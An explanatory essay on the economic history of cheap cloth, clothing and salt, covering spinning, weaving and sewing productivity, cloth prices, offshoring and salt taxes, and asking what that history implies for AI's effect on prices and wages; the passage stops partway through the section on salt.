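# How cloth, clothing and salt became abundant, and what that history implies for AI

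## Comparing AI with goods that became cheap

Cloth, clothing and salt were once expensive. Families patched their clothes and handed them down, and governments raised substantial revenue by taxing salt. Industrial production then made all three so cheap that most people in rich countries barely notice what they pay for them. People now cite these goods when they predict the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that can write, program, translate and reason. They expect AI to make thinking work cheap, as machines did with cloth and salt.

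In *The price of salt* (2023), a post on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin compares AI-generated content with salt. Salt used to be expensive "like gold", he writes, and is now so nearly free that a bag of salted nuts costs no more than an unsalted one. He says the same happened to computer chips and disk storage, and that "content" is next, now that computers illustrate, write and compose. The post is a few lines long and gives no price for salt or gold, so it illustrates the idea but isn't much evidence for it.

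Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, makes the same forecast without comparing AI to salt. "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he also expects the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. In an earlier essay, *Three Observations*, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use.

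"Too cheap to meter" describes a good so cheap that the seller doesn't measure how much each customer uses. The phrase has a poor record. Sam Altman borrowed it from the energy industry and admitted in March 2026 that it "didn't quite work" there, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. Internet enthusiasts had once made the same promise about information, as Kirgis (2026) points out in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*. At the March event, Altman also imagined people buying intelligence "on a meter", like water or electricity. A metered good can be cheap, but customers still pay for what they use.

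Many economists compare AI with the loom instead. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) use the example of the handloom weavers of early industrial Britain, who usually worked at home on hand-driven looms. Their pay collapsed as factories adopted power looms, which ran on water or steam. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that the effect on workers could be as bad or worse if firms use AI mainly to replace and watch their staff. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the same decades in Britain. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) rejects the common belief that the average British worker waited fifty years for a rise in wages.

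### Two claims in one comparison

Some of this disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that when a product becomes cheap, people who could afford little of it can have plenty. The second is that when machines take over work, the people who used to do it lose pay or have to find something else. A salt boiler could lose his job to a new way of making salt, but not to the low price of salt itself. Godin's post starts with the first claim and ends with the second, in its advice to have computers "work for you, not compete with you". Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* also combines the claims, citing job change after the industrial revolution as a reason to expect that people will adapt to cheap intelligence.

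Acemoglu and Johnson report that the price of cotton clothing fell while the real wages of handloom weavers (their pay adjusted for changes in prices) more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Cheaper clothing could not make up for the loss, because clothing was a small part of working people's spending. A product can therefore become cheap while the people who make it become poorer.

Harford (2026) argues in *Liberated by technology (again)* that an invention that saves labour on one step of the work need not save labour overall, because people often "spend" the saving, for instance on more clothes. He describes a Connecticut business of 1860 in which 400 people with sewing machines made as many shirts as 2,000 hand stitchers. The machine workers earned $4 a week and the hand sewers $3. On Harford's figures for output per worker, the labour cost of stitching a shirt fell from a little over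 60 cents to about 17. Whether the other 1,600 stitchers still had work depended on how many more shirts people bought. If the whole trade had switched to machines, shirt sales would have had to grow fivefold to keep everyone sewing, and the price of a shirt fell proportionally less than the cost of stitching it, since it also had to cover the cloth.

The size of the improvement matters as well. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers as a whole do far better if AI greatly outperforms people at the jobs it takes. Part of the reasoning concerns prices. A machine that is barely better than the worker takes the job and leaves the price about where it was, while one that is a hundred times better also makes the product far cheaper for every buyer, including the displaced worker.

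### The terms

The *real price* of a good is its price corrected for general inflation. If a yard of cloth costs ten cents, as it did forty years ago, but other prices have doubled, its real price has halved.

The *labour-time price* is how long a typical worker must work to buy the good. A ten-cent yard of cloth takes an hour's work to buy at a wage of ten cents an hour, and half an hour's work at twenty. Where pay has risen faster than prices in general, the labour-time price falls further than the real price. A bag of salt could keep the same real price for a century and still take only a tenth as much working time to buy as it did at the start.

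Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, links this measure to technology with one line of algebra. Suppose that mills compete and that labour is their only cost. Then the price of a yard is

p = w / A

where w is the hourly wage and A is the number of yards a worker makes in an hour. Divide both sides by w and the labour-time price comes out as 1/A, the hours of work in a yard (for a buyer who earns the same wage as the weaver). Double the output per hour and cloth costs half as much working time.

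The real price and the labour-time price can get mixed up even in good sources. Bessen estimates that the inflation-adjusted price of American cotton cloth fell about a thousandfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour rose more than eight-hundredfold. But income per head rose about thirtyfold over the same period. If wages roughly kept up with income, the formula implies that the real price fell by closer to thirtyfold and the labour-time price by around eight-hundredfold. The thousandfold figure therefore looks like a fall in the labour-time price, not the inflation-adjusted price.

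*Price elasticity of demand* is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. If cloth becomes one percent cheaper and people buy two percent more, the elasticity is 2. If salt becomes one percent cheaper and people buy only 0.2 percent more, it is 0.2. Demand is *elastic* above 1 and *inelastic* below 1. At exactly 1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. Harford illustrates the difference with housework. When washing machines made laundry easier, people washed far more clothes, but dishwashers did not make people want to wash their plates more often.

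Elasticity also determines how cheaper cloth affects employment. In Bessen's model, the number of textile workers is the quantity of cloth sold divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises by one percent, the price falls by one percent, sales rise by ε percent, where ε is the elasticity of demand, and employment changes by ε − 1 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the mills employ one percent more people, although each yard needs less work. With an elasticity of 0.2, they employ 0.8 percent fewer. This assumes that the mills compete and that machines make workers more productive without replacing them altogether. Bessen holds that complete replacement has been rare, but people disagree about whether it will stay rare with AI.

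*Saturation* is the point at which buyers want little more of a good even if its price falls further. Bessen's example is a person who will pay a great deal for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth draperies only when cloth is cheap. Once that person has enough clothes and draperies, they will buy very little more cloth if the price drops again. Most cooks reach saturation sooner with salt.

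A *task* is one step of work that a person or machine can do, such as spinning yarn or sewing a seam. Most jobs contain several. *Automation* happens when a machine takes over a task that people did, as the power loom took over weaving. A technology can also create *new tasks*, which are work for people that did not exist before. Power looms created repair jobs, but never enough to absorb the weavers.

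A *general-purpose technology* is one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts it with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. The power loom was similarly narrow because it only wove cloth, but the steam engine that drove it also pumped out coal mines and pulled trains. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology like steam, because it has uses in so many fields and offers new ways of coming up with ideas. Salt is therefore better compared with something AI produces, such as a paragraph or a picture, than with AI itself, which looks more like the steam engine.

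### How to test a historical analogy

An argument from analogy concludes that two things alike in some known ways are also alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting the likenesses is a poor way to judge such an argument. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets circle the sun as the Earth does, that they spin, and that several have moons, and concluded that they might well have inhabitants. These likenesses were real but had little to do with what produces living things.

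Two of the stricter conditions that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 for arguing by analogy are useful here. The features the two cases share must be causally connected to the result being carried over, and no essential property or cause in the old case may be known to be missing from the new one. In practice, this means identifying the mechanism that produced the past result and checking whether it operates in the new case.

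Cloth became cheap and abundant because machines cut the hours of work needed to make a yard, competing mills passed the saving on, and buyers responded by buying more. A comparison with AI needs separate evidence for each of these steps, and the fact that both were once scarce is not evidence for any of them. The weavers fared badly for different reasons. A machine took over their task, no other trade nearby was growing fast enough to employ them, and they had neither the vote nor the legal right to bargain together. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) draws general conditions from such cases: new technology raises wages only when it creates new tasks or new demand in related trades, and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

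The encyclopedia entry calls the causal condition in Hesse's test arguably too restrictive, and gives Benjamin Franklin as a counterexample. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity of the laboratory, and predicted from the list, without knowing a cause, that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. But he also wrote "Let the experiment be made". A loose argument is good enough for a prediction that someone can check next month, but a forecast about wages in twenty years can't be checked soon, so it makes sense to hold it to Hesse's stricter standard.

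The economist Paul Krugman raises a more basic objection in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026). He looks for historical examples himself but calls the exercise "somewhat odd", since a transformative technology is by definition something new. Comparing mechanisms avoids part of this problem, because competition between sellers isn't new, and neither are buyers who already have as much of a good as they want.

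The economist Anton Korinek, in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, argues that an AI able to perform any cognitive task would leave few economic roles that only people can fill. A power loom could only weave, so displaced workers could, at least in principle, move to other work. If Korinek is right, AI would remove most of that other work, which was essential to the eventual recovery. The history of cloth and salt would then be no guide to AI's effect on jobs, though it might still be a decent guide to its effect on prices.

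### Five questions about AI

Applied to AI, the test becomes five questions, and the answers need not all point the same way.

Cloth became cheap because machines removed labour from nearly every step of making it, while the cost of salt depended on taxes as well as techniques. For AI, the questions are what is lowering the cost of a given quality of output and whether sellers pass the saving on to buyers. Altman's claim of a tenfold fall each year is only about cost.

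Another open question is how much more thinking work people will buy as it gets cheaper, and when demand will saturate. Demand for legal advice might turn out to be like demand for clean clothes or like demand for clean dishes, and it could easily differ for other kinds of work. Bessen treats this question as central in *Automation and jobs*. He argues that American cotton mills added workers for about a century while they automated, and later lost them, because the elasticity of demand had changed.

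The effect on workers depends partly on that answer, and partly on whether new tasks appear and who has the power to claim the gains. Averages can hide large losses for some workers, as when weavers' wages collapsed while their country's output was growing.

When one thing becomes cheap, something else also tends to become scarce, which is easy to miss in a comparison with salt. Kirgis cites the remark by Herbert Simon, a theorist of information, that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention", and suggests that abundant AI will similarly use up expertise, collaboration and reliable signs of who wrote what. These are conjectures, and some look stronger than others, but it is useful to ask what any newly cheap good makes scarce.

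The last question is how long the gains take. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam brought its gains only after 1830, and that they were smaller than people had believed. Kishtainy expects AI to raise productivity faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though perhaps less spectacularly than its enthusiasts hope. The timing matters most to people already working. Acemoglu and Johnson note that, by many estimates, British labourers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with what the new machines had made possible.

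## How machines made yarn, cloth and clothing cheap

Making a cotton shirt involves spinning fibres into yarn, weaving the yarn into cloth and sewing the cloth into a garment. Machines changed spinning from the 1760s, weaving from the early 1800s and sewing from the 1850s. They saved far more labour in spinning and weaving than in sewing, so making the cloth for a shirt now takes almost no labour, but someone still spends a good while sewing it by machine.

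### Spinning

Raw cotton is a tangle of short fibres. Before 1760 a worker first carded it, brushing it between wire-toothed boards until the fibres lay roughly parallel, and then a spinner made it into yarn on a wheel. Spinning involves drawing out the fibres, twisting them so that they hold together, and winding the yarn onto a spindle (Munro 2012, *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods*). A hand wheel had one spindle, so it made one thread at a time. Nearly all the spinners were women and children working at home, mostly for piece rates, according to the British Academy's *Stranded spinsters*.

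Cloth is woven from warp threads, which run its length and have to bear the strain of the loom, and weft threads, which cross them and can be softer. English spinners could not make cotton thread strong enough for the warp, so English "cottons" were usually fustians, which had linen warps. These sold badly abroad against Indian cloth. Munro thinks the inventors wanted better yarn at least as much as cheaper yarn, though he says the standard textbooks don't mention this.

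James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, let one person turn a row of spindles with a single wheel. It was cheap and fitted into a cottage, but it made only soft weft. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew the fibres out between rollers and twisted them in one continuous movement. Its thread was strong enough for warps, but the frame needed water power and therefore a mill. Samuel Crompton's mule of about 1779 drew out the thread on a moving carriage and could make either warp or weft, coarse or fine.

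Acemoglu and Johnson give the best-known measure of the labour this saved. They write that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand, 2,000 hours with the mule around 1780, 1,000 around 1790, and 300 by about 1795, when power drove part of the mule's movement. On those figures, the mule cut the labour by more than 99 percent within about fifteen years.

However, the figures are for very fine yarn. Spinners grade yarn by its count, the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound, so a higher count means a thinner thread. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) point out in *After the great inventions* that the 50,000-hour figure is for yarn of count 80. Nobody in Britain spun cotton that fine before the mule, so the estimate of hand-spinning speed comes from Indian spinners.

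Ordinary English yarn in the mid-eighteenth century had a count of about 16. Maw and colleagues estimate that a woman at a wheel spun eight hanks of it a day, or half a pound. If she worked twelve hours a day, 100 pounds took her about 2,400 hours, roughly a twentieth of the famous figure. The fine yarn has five times as much thread per pound, and each yard took about four times as long to spin.

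Even the half-pound figure is uncertain. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider used records of what spinners produced and earned to estimate a little over 0.4 pounds a day for cotton. Other historians have assumed a full pound, which would halve the labour saving at every later date.

The first machines were only modestly more productive than this ordinary hand spinner. In the 1770s a worker on a jenny produced about three times as much yarn as a woman at a wheel, a worker on a mule five times as much and a worker on a water frame a little over six times. Each spindle on a 16-spindle jenny produced only a fifth as much yarn as a wheel, because the machine was clumsier than human fingers at drawing and twisting, and the spinner kept stopping to mend broken threads.

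By the 1790s the gain over the hand wheel was nine to eighteen times, and by the early 1830s it was about a hundred times. Most of the gain therefore came from fifty years of improvements to existing machines. In 1772 Arkwright expected that each of his workers would soon make a thousand hanks a day, but mills did not reach that rate until well into the nineteenth century.

Maw and colleagues tracked improvements in spinning machines using 1,465 newspaper advertisements for new and second-hand machines, which often gave the number of spindles. Between the 1790s and the early 1830s, the average number of spindles per mule rose by 76 percent. Each worker ran 39 percent more mules, since power now did some of the pushing and a spinner with two child helpers could manage a pair. Each spindle also made 140 percent more yarn, mainly because it turned faster. Together, these changes increased yarn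 per worker almost sixfold (1.76 × 1.39 × 2.40). The advertisements are good evidence for the size of the machines, but the output figures come from scattered records that the researchers call fragmentary.

### Weaving

A handloom holds the warp threads tight between two rollers. The weaver presses a treadle to raise half of them, sends a shuttle carrying the weft through the gap, and beats the new thread against the finished cloth. Each crossing of the shuttle is called a pick. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, studies a standard cotton cloth that printers bought in pieces 29 yards long and 28 inches wide. Each piece needed 87,696 picks. A good weaver made 100 picks a minute while the shuttle was moving, but spent about a third of the time setting up and mending threads, so he averaged 65. At that speed, a piece took him about 22.5 hours.

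John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 was an early attempt to speed up weaving. The weaver pulled a cord that knocked the shuttle from side to side, which could double output and meant that wide looms no longer needed a second weaver. Munro rejects an old account in which the faster weavers ran short of yarn and the shortage led inventors to mechanise spinning, because inventors were already trying to do so in the 1720s, and because cotton weavers, who worked alone at narrow looms, took up the flying shuttle late.

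Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built a power loom in the mid-1780s that took two men to operate. He spent about £30,000 on improving his looms and never made a profit from them. The first commercially successful design was William Horrocks's loom of 1803, which averaged 35 picks a minute, about half the speed of a good handloom weaver.

Horrocks's loom was profitable anyway, for reasons that had little to do with speed. Factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid the women who worked it less than handloom weavers earned. Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, a separate invention, coated the warp threads with flour paste before they went on the loom, so the weaver no longer had to stop to do it. One weaver with an assistant could then look after two looms.

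In 1803, a weaver with two power looms running at 35 picks a minute made 70 picks a minute, barely more than a hand weaver's 65. Allen gives 76 picks a minute for the looms that followed Richard Roberts's patents of 1822, and about 100 by 1836, 130 in 1842 and 200 by 1860. A weaver with two looms running at 76 picks a minute made 2.3 times as many picks per hour as a hand weaver. If the factory weaver worked 72 hours a week and the hand weaver 47.5, as Allen assumes, the factory weaver made about 3.5 times as many picks a week.

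This matches an account from the time by Richard Guest, an early historian of the cotton trade, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*. He reported that a boy or girl of fourteen or fifteen with two steam looms could weave three and a half times as much as the best hand weaver.

A common estimate puts the lead at about 7.5 to 1 by the mid-1820s. That is roughly double what Allen's speeds imply for a weaver with two looms, so it probably describes the quickest weavers on easy cloth. At Allen's speeds, a weaver with two looms would not have reached that lead until some time between 1842 and 1860, although by then many weavers were tending more than two.

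### Better looms and more looms

A weaver can make more cloth because each loom is better or because she looks after more of them. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, separates these effects for American cotton mills between 1810 and 1910. His model of a weaving room reduces to

cloth per weaver per hour = k × s × u

where k is the number of looms per weaver, s is the number of yards a loom could weave in an hour if it never stopped, and u is the share of the time it actually runs. A loom that could weave four yards an hour but stands idle a quarter of the time weaves three. Looms stop whenever a thread breaks or a bobbin runs out, and a beginner might keep hers running only 20 percent of the time.

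Around 1810 a hand weaver made about 1.5 yards an hour on one loom. In 1901 a weaver in a mill making similar coarse cloth looked after 7.3 looms, and each loom made 5.1 yards an hour, for a total of 37 yards. The weaver's hourly output was 25 times higher because each loom made about 3.4 times as much cloth and each weaver ran 7.3 times as many looms.

The larger factor, the increase in looms per weaver, also had several causes. Some inventions made looms easier to supervise. The weft fork, for example, stopped the loom when the weft thread broke or ran out, so the weaver no longer had to wind the cloth back to where the thread had stopped. Bessen estimates that the century's major inventions roughly doubled the number of looms per weaver. Rising wages also led mills to assign more looms to each worker, but he finds that this raised the number by only about 12 percent. He attributes most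 of the remaining increase to weavers' skill.

The best evidence comes from the payroll of the Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts. In 1842 its managers gave each weaver three looms instead of two. The weavers couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent. About a year and a half later the looms were back at their old speed, and each loom produced nearly as much cloth as before. The weavers had learned to spot trouble early and to plan their rounds. New weavers also took longer to become good at running three or four looms than an earlier group had taken to become good at running two.

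Some historians of Lowell think instead that the owners simply made the women work harder. Bessen accepts that they may have, but he notes that output per worker did not peak in June and July 1842, when the piece rate, and so the reward for effort, was highest. It rose only in early 1844, after the weavers had had time to learn. He argues that the owners waited until 1842 because the cloth lost while weavers learned cost less by then, relative to wages. Weavers were also staying longer in the job, which gave the mill more time to profit from their skill.

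Between 1835 and 1855, the cloth each Lawrence weaver made per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year, and Bessen estimates that new devices contributed at most 0.3 percentage points of that. Over the whole century, he attributes about one point of the 3.2 percent annual growth to learning and about two to inventions and other changes. The payroll covers one room in one mill, so the exact split may not hold elsewhere, but better looms clearly did not produce the whole gain.

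### The price of cloth

In *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*, Harley tracks the price of the printing cloth that Allen studied. The figures below are real prices in shillings for a 29-yard piece, averaged over several years. The yarn and raw cotton columns give the cost of those materials in each piece.

| Years | Cloth | Yarn | Raw cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
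| 1782–85 | 49.0 | 42.9 | 11.4 |
| 1796–1800 | 30.9 | 20.0 | 11.8 |
| 1811–15 | 19.5 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| 1826–30 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

The real price of the cloth fell by four-fifths in about 45 years. Nearly three-quarters of that fall came from spinning, as the gap between the price of yarn and the price of the cotton in it shrank from 31.5 shillings to 2.5. Cheaper raw cotton, much of it produced by enslaved people in the American South, accounted for about another fifth.

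Cloth became cheap between the early 1780s and the late 1820s mainly because yarn did, and weaving contributed very little. The gap between the price of cloth and the price of its yarn was 6.1 shillings at the start of that period, rose to 10.9 in the late 1790s, and was still 4.5 at the end. Cheap yarn brought a rush of orders for cloth while the looms stayed much the same, so weavers and their employers could charge more until other workers moved into the trade. The power loom began to narrow the gap only in the mid-1820s.

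For prices to fall, mills also had to pass their savings on to buyers, and Harley checks this in the account books of three firms. Arkwright and his partners made large profits while his patent kept others out. When the patent lapsed in the early 1780s, competitors quickly entered the market, and by 1787 British manufacturers were asking the government for help against Indian goods that sold for 20 percent less than their own lowest prices.

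The accounts of three textile firms also show returns that Harley considers ordinary for a risky business. From 1777 to 1809 the weaving firm of Cardwell and Birley earned an average of 12.5 percent a year on its capital, or 11.4 percent after an allowance for the partners' own work. Samuel Greg's spinning mill at Quarry Bank earned between 10 and 13 percent after Harley deducted a manager's salary and wear on the machines. The Gray family's spinning firm in Bolton lost money on average between 1801 and 1810. The sample is small, but all three firms prospered in the long run and many rivals went bankrupt, so the industry as a whole probably earned less.

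Estimates of how far cotton prices fell vary widely, partly because they track different goods. Between the late 1780s and the mid-1820s, the real price of coarse weft yarn (count 18) fell from 47 pence a pound to 10, while that of very fine yarn (count 100) fell from 761 pence to 52. Estimates based on muslin therefore show a much steeper fall than those based on cheap calico. Harley tracks printing cloth, which lies between the two, and he admits that it is slightly unrepresentative of the 1780s, when most cloth used coarser yarn.

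Inflation hides some of the fall in the price of yarn. Coarse weft cost 33 pence a pound in 1769 and still cost 33 pence in the late 1790s, but other prices rose sharply during the wars with France. Harley corrects for this and finds that the yarn became about a quarter cheaper between the early 1780s and the late 1790s.

Historians also disagree about what the early records measure. *Factory costs, market prices, and Indian calicos* (1999), a comment on Harley's earlier work on these prices, discusses the difference between factory costs and full market prices from 1779 to 1798, and the price of Indian cloth. A manufacturer's cost leaves out what merchants added before the cloth reached a buyer. If the early figures are costs and the later ones are market prices, the series starts too low and cloth prices fell more than Harley found. A series that begins in the 1780s also misses any effect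 the first spinning machines had already had on prices.

### Sewing

By 1830 yarn and cloth were cheap, but people still sewed every shirt by hand. Harford describes a Connecticut shirt business where the weekly wage divided by the labour cost of a shirt implies that a hand sewer made nearly five shirts a week in 1860 and a worker with a machine made about 24. In a sixty-hour week, that is about 12 and a half hours per shirt by hand and two and a half by machine.

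Elias Howe patented a sewing machine in 1846, and Isaac Singer began selling a more practical one in the early 1850s. The machine pushes a needle through the cloth and locks its thread around a second thread underneath, many times faster than a person can stitch by hand. The operator still has to pick up the pieces, match their edges, steer them under the needle and turn them at the corners. This handling helps to explain why the sewing machine saved much less labour than the spinning machines did.

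Factories saved more time by reorganising the work. A tailor, or a woman sewing for her family, made one garment to fit one person. A factory selling ready-made clothes in standard sizes could cut many layers of cloth at once and have each worker sew the same seam all day. The sewing machine made this more profitable, but the gain also depended on customers accepting clothes that fitted only approximately.

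People still guide most of the seams in the world's clothing, because cloth is hard for robots to handle. A car door keeps its shape when a robot arm lifts it, so the arm can follow the same path every time. But a sleeve sags, folds and stretches, and two layers of it can slide apart under the needle. A person feels this happening and corrects it without thinking.

Engineers have tried to get round the problem. In 2016 the American inventor Jonathan Zornow had an industrial robot sew a T-shirt after stiffening the cloth with a water-soluble plastic. The company SoftWear Automation instead used cameras to track the fabric while a machine moved it flat across a table. Both methods work better on simple, mostly flat pieces than on collars, cuffs and set-in sleeves.

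### The labour in one shirt

A rough calculation combines the three steps, using the same shirt at every date. The shirt is made from an eighth of a piece of Allen's printing cloth, or about 3.6 yards of narrow cloth. That cloth contains 0.58 pounds of yarn, which is nearly 21 hanks, or about ten miles of thread. Weaving the cloth takes 10,962 picks.

Before 1760, a hand spinner making eight hanks in a twelve-hour day needed about 31 hours to spin the yarn. Maw and colleagues cite evidence that one woman could prepare cotton for three spinners, which adds about 10 hours. Weaving took 2.8 hours at 65 picks a minute, and sewing took 12.5. The total of about 57 hours is probably too low, because the cloth uses finer yarn than English spinners usually made and a weaver without a flying shuttle would have been slower. If the spinner made a pound of ordinary yarn a day, as some historians believe,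 the total falls to about 36 hours.

Around 1830, spinning and preparation took about a hundredth of the earlier time, or 24 minutes. This estimate relies on the finding by Maw and colleagues that productivity rose by a similar amount when they included the workers who prepared the cotton. Weaving on two power looms at 76 picks a minute took 1.2 hours of the weaver's time, not counting her assistant or the workers who dressed the warp. Sewing still took as long as before, so the shirt took about 14 hours in total.

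Around 1900, British spinners produced nearly four times as much per worker as in the 1830s, so the yarn took about 6 minutes. An American weaver with 6.7 looms, the average in the mills Bessen lists for 1900–10, would have needed about 11 minutes for the cloth. The sewing time of two and a half hours is the 1860 figure. Factories were probably sewing faster by 1900, so the total of 2.8 hours is more likely too high than too low.

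Bessen found that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose eight-hundredfold. Nearly thirtyfold of that came in the nineteenth century, which leaves a further 27-fold since then. On that basis, spinning and weaving together now take under 40 seconds. The sewing time of half an hour for a simple shirt with a collar and buttons is an assumption, and a fast factory might need 20 minutes and a slow one 45.

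| Date | Spinning and preparing | Weaving | Sewing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1760 | 42 hours | 2.8 hours | 12.5 hours | 57 hours |
| About 1830 | 24 minutes | 1.2 hours | 12.5 hours | 14 hours |
| About 1900 | 6 minutes | 11 minutes | 2.5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Today | under 40 seconds (with weaving) | – | 30 minutes | about half an hour |

The cloth in the shirt now takes several thousand times less labour than it did before 1760, but the whole shirt takes only about a hundred times less. Sewing rose from about a fifth of the work in 1760 to close to nine-tenths by 1830 because the other work had shrunk. Further improvements in spinning or weaving can now save a few seconds at most. The same limit applies to a job in which AI does some tasks and people do the rest, because the total labour can't fall below the time the human tasks take.

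### Low wages and machines

The table counts hours but doesn't show who works them or what they earn. The cost of sewing a shirt depends on both hours and pay, so a company can cut it by reducing either. Machines reduce the hours. Moving the sewing to a country with lower wages can make the shirt just as cheap for the customer, even if it takes as long to sew as before.

In the early 1700s, India was the world's main exporter of cotton cloth. British wages were then more than four times as high as Indian wages, Broadberry and Gupta (2009) report in *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700–1850*. They argue that high wages pushed British producers towards machines.

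If British and Indian hand spinners worked at the same speed, British machines had to raise output per worker more than fourfold to match the Indian labour cost of yarn. The jenny of the 1770s raised it about threefold, which was not enough, while the water frame raised it a little over sixfold, which was. This comparison ignores the cost of the machines and differences in the yarn, but it shows why early machine spinning was not automatically cheaper than skilled, low-paid hand spinning.

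Companies in rich countries later moved sewing the other way, to places with low wages. Making cloth by then took so few hours of work that low wages could save the most in sewing. American factories employed more than 900,000 people making clothes in 1990 and only about a tenth as many by the early 2020s. Today around four million people work in clothing factories in Bangladesh alone. Between 1990 and the early 2020s, the American consumer price index for clothing barely changed while prices in general more than doubled, so the real price of clothes fell by more than half.

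Imports from low-wage countries account for a large part of that fall, since no machine came close to halving sewing time in those years. Cheaper fabrics and stronger competition between shops also helped, though it is hard to say exactly how much each contributed. In cloth making, by contrast, American broadwoven textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and Bessen attributes most of that decline to technology and changing demand, with trade mattering more from the mid-1990s.

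The difference matters to anyone using clothing as an example of abundance. Suppose a shirt takes half an hour to sew, and the buyer earns ten times as much as the garment worker who sews it. The buyer earns the cost of the sewing in three minutes, while the worker would need thirty. If the worker's wage doubles and the buyer's does not, the buyer needs six minutes. A machine that cut the sewing time to three minutes would make the sewing cheap for both of them, and it would stay cheap as the worker's wage rose.

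Low wages can also keep such a machine from being built. Allen calculates that Horrocks's power loom, with a dressing machine, could earn investors 15 percent a year at 38 picks a minute, because it replaced handloom weavers who were unusually well paid. If the weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, the loom would have had to reach about 64 picks a minute to break even, which took inventors roughly another two decades.

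In the 1840s, linen makers in Ulster still used handlooms because a weaver there cost only about a shilling a day. Power looms had already driven most of Britain's cotton handloom weavers out of business, and they could weave linen with small changes. After the Famine, deaths and emigration made workers scarce, wages rose, and the mills began to install power looms.

Clothing factories face the same calculation with sewing robots. A robot that saves half an hour of work on each shirt saves ten dollars where labor costs twenty dollars an hour, but only fifty cents where it costs one dollar an hour. If the robot cost two dollars a shirt to run, it would save money in the high-wage country but lose money in the low-wage one, where most sewing now takes place.

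## How salt became cheap, and how taxes and cartels kept it dear

Before machines, a shirt was expensive mainly because it took so many hours to make. Salt, by contrast, cost about £1 a ton at the works in England in 1822, and the buyer then paid a tax of £30 a ton. Better methods made salt cheaper to produce over the centuries, but governments, and later the salt makers, often stopped the savings from reaching buyers.

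### Worth its weight in gold?

Before refrigeration, people salted meat, fish and butter to keep them through the winter. Farmers fed salt to their cattle, and people need it too, because they lose it in sweat and can store only a couple of days' supply. The historian Anton Howes, who writes the newsletter Age of Invention, points out that food and drink took 75 to 85 percent of a typical household's spending a few hundred years ago. Anything that made food last longer or taste better therefore greatly improved people's lives.

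None of this made salt as expensive as gold, contrary to Godin's post. In a parliamentary debate of February 1822, recorded in Hansard, one MP put the price of salt for the poor at 18 shillings a bushel. A bushel of salt weighed 56 pounds, so a pound cost just under 4 pence. A pound of gold cost about 13,600 pence at the Royal Mint's price, or about 3,500 times as much, even though England taxed salt heavily. Howes also dismisses as a myth the story that the word "salary" comes from Roman soldiers being paid in salt.

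Stories of traders swapping salt for its weight in gold usually come from the Sahara, where camels had carried the salt for weeks. If any of them are true, the price reflected the cost of the journey more than the cost of producing the salt.

Salt still took a noticeable share of a labourer's wages. John Calcraft, the MP who opened the 1822 debate, quoted a 1769 boast by the politician Edmund Burke that the English paid 2 pence a pound for salt while the French paid 5. If an English farm labourer then earned about 14 pence for a twelve-hour day and a French one the equivalent of 10, the Englishman had to work less than two hours for a pound of salt and the Frenchman six. By 1822 an English labourer on 10 shillings a week had to work a little over two hours for it. These wages are rough, but the gap between the two countries is so wide that more exact figures would not close it.

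Calcraft said the tax alone cost a labourer 20 to 25 shillings a year, which was at least two weeks' pay. The Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that the tax raised only £1.5 million, or about 2 shillings a head, whereas 20 shillings a head would have raised over £14 million. Calcraft's labourer was presumably buying for a family, which explains part of the gap. At 2 shillings a head, a family of five paid 10 shillings, plus the profit that shopkeepers added on the tax they had paid in advance. The burden was probably between one and two weeks' wages a year.

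### Getting the water out

Most of the work in making white salt goes into removing water. Sea water contains about 3.5 percent salts, and a salt maker must evaporate about 38 kilograms of it to get one kilogram of salt (Gittins 2005, *Salt, Salt Making, and the Rise of Cheshire*). Brine from springs that run over buried rock salt can be more than a quarter salt, so the maker must remove less than three kilograms of water for each kilogram of salt.

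Where summers are dry, the sun can evaporate sea water, so no fuel is needed. Workers let the water into shallow ponds and wait while the chalk and gypsum settle. They then run the strong brine into smaller ponds and collect the salt crystals before the bitter magnesium salts can form. The Roman writer Pliny described a similar method in the first century. England was too wet for this, so it bought "bay salt" from the Atlantic coast of France. By one guess, bay salt made up two-thirds of the roughly 40,000 tons of salt that the English used in the 1520s.

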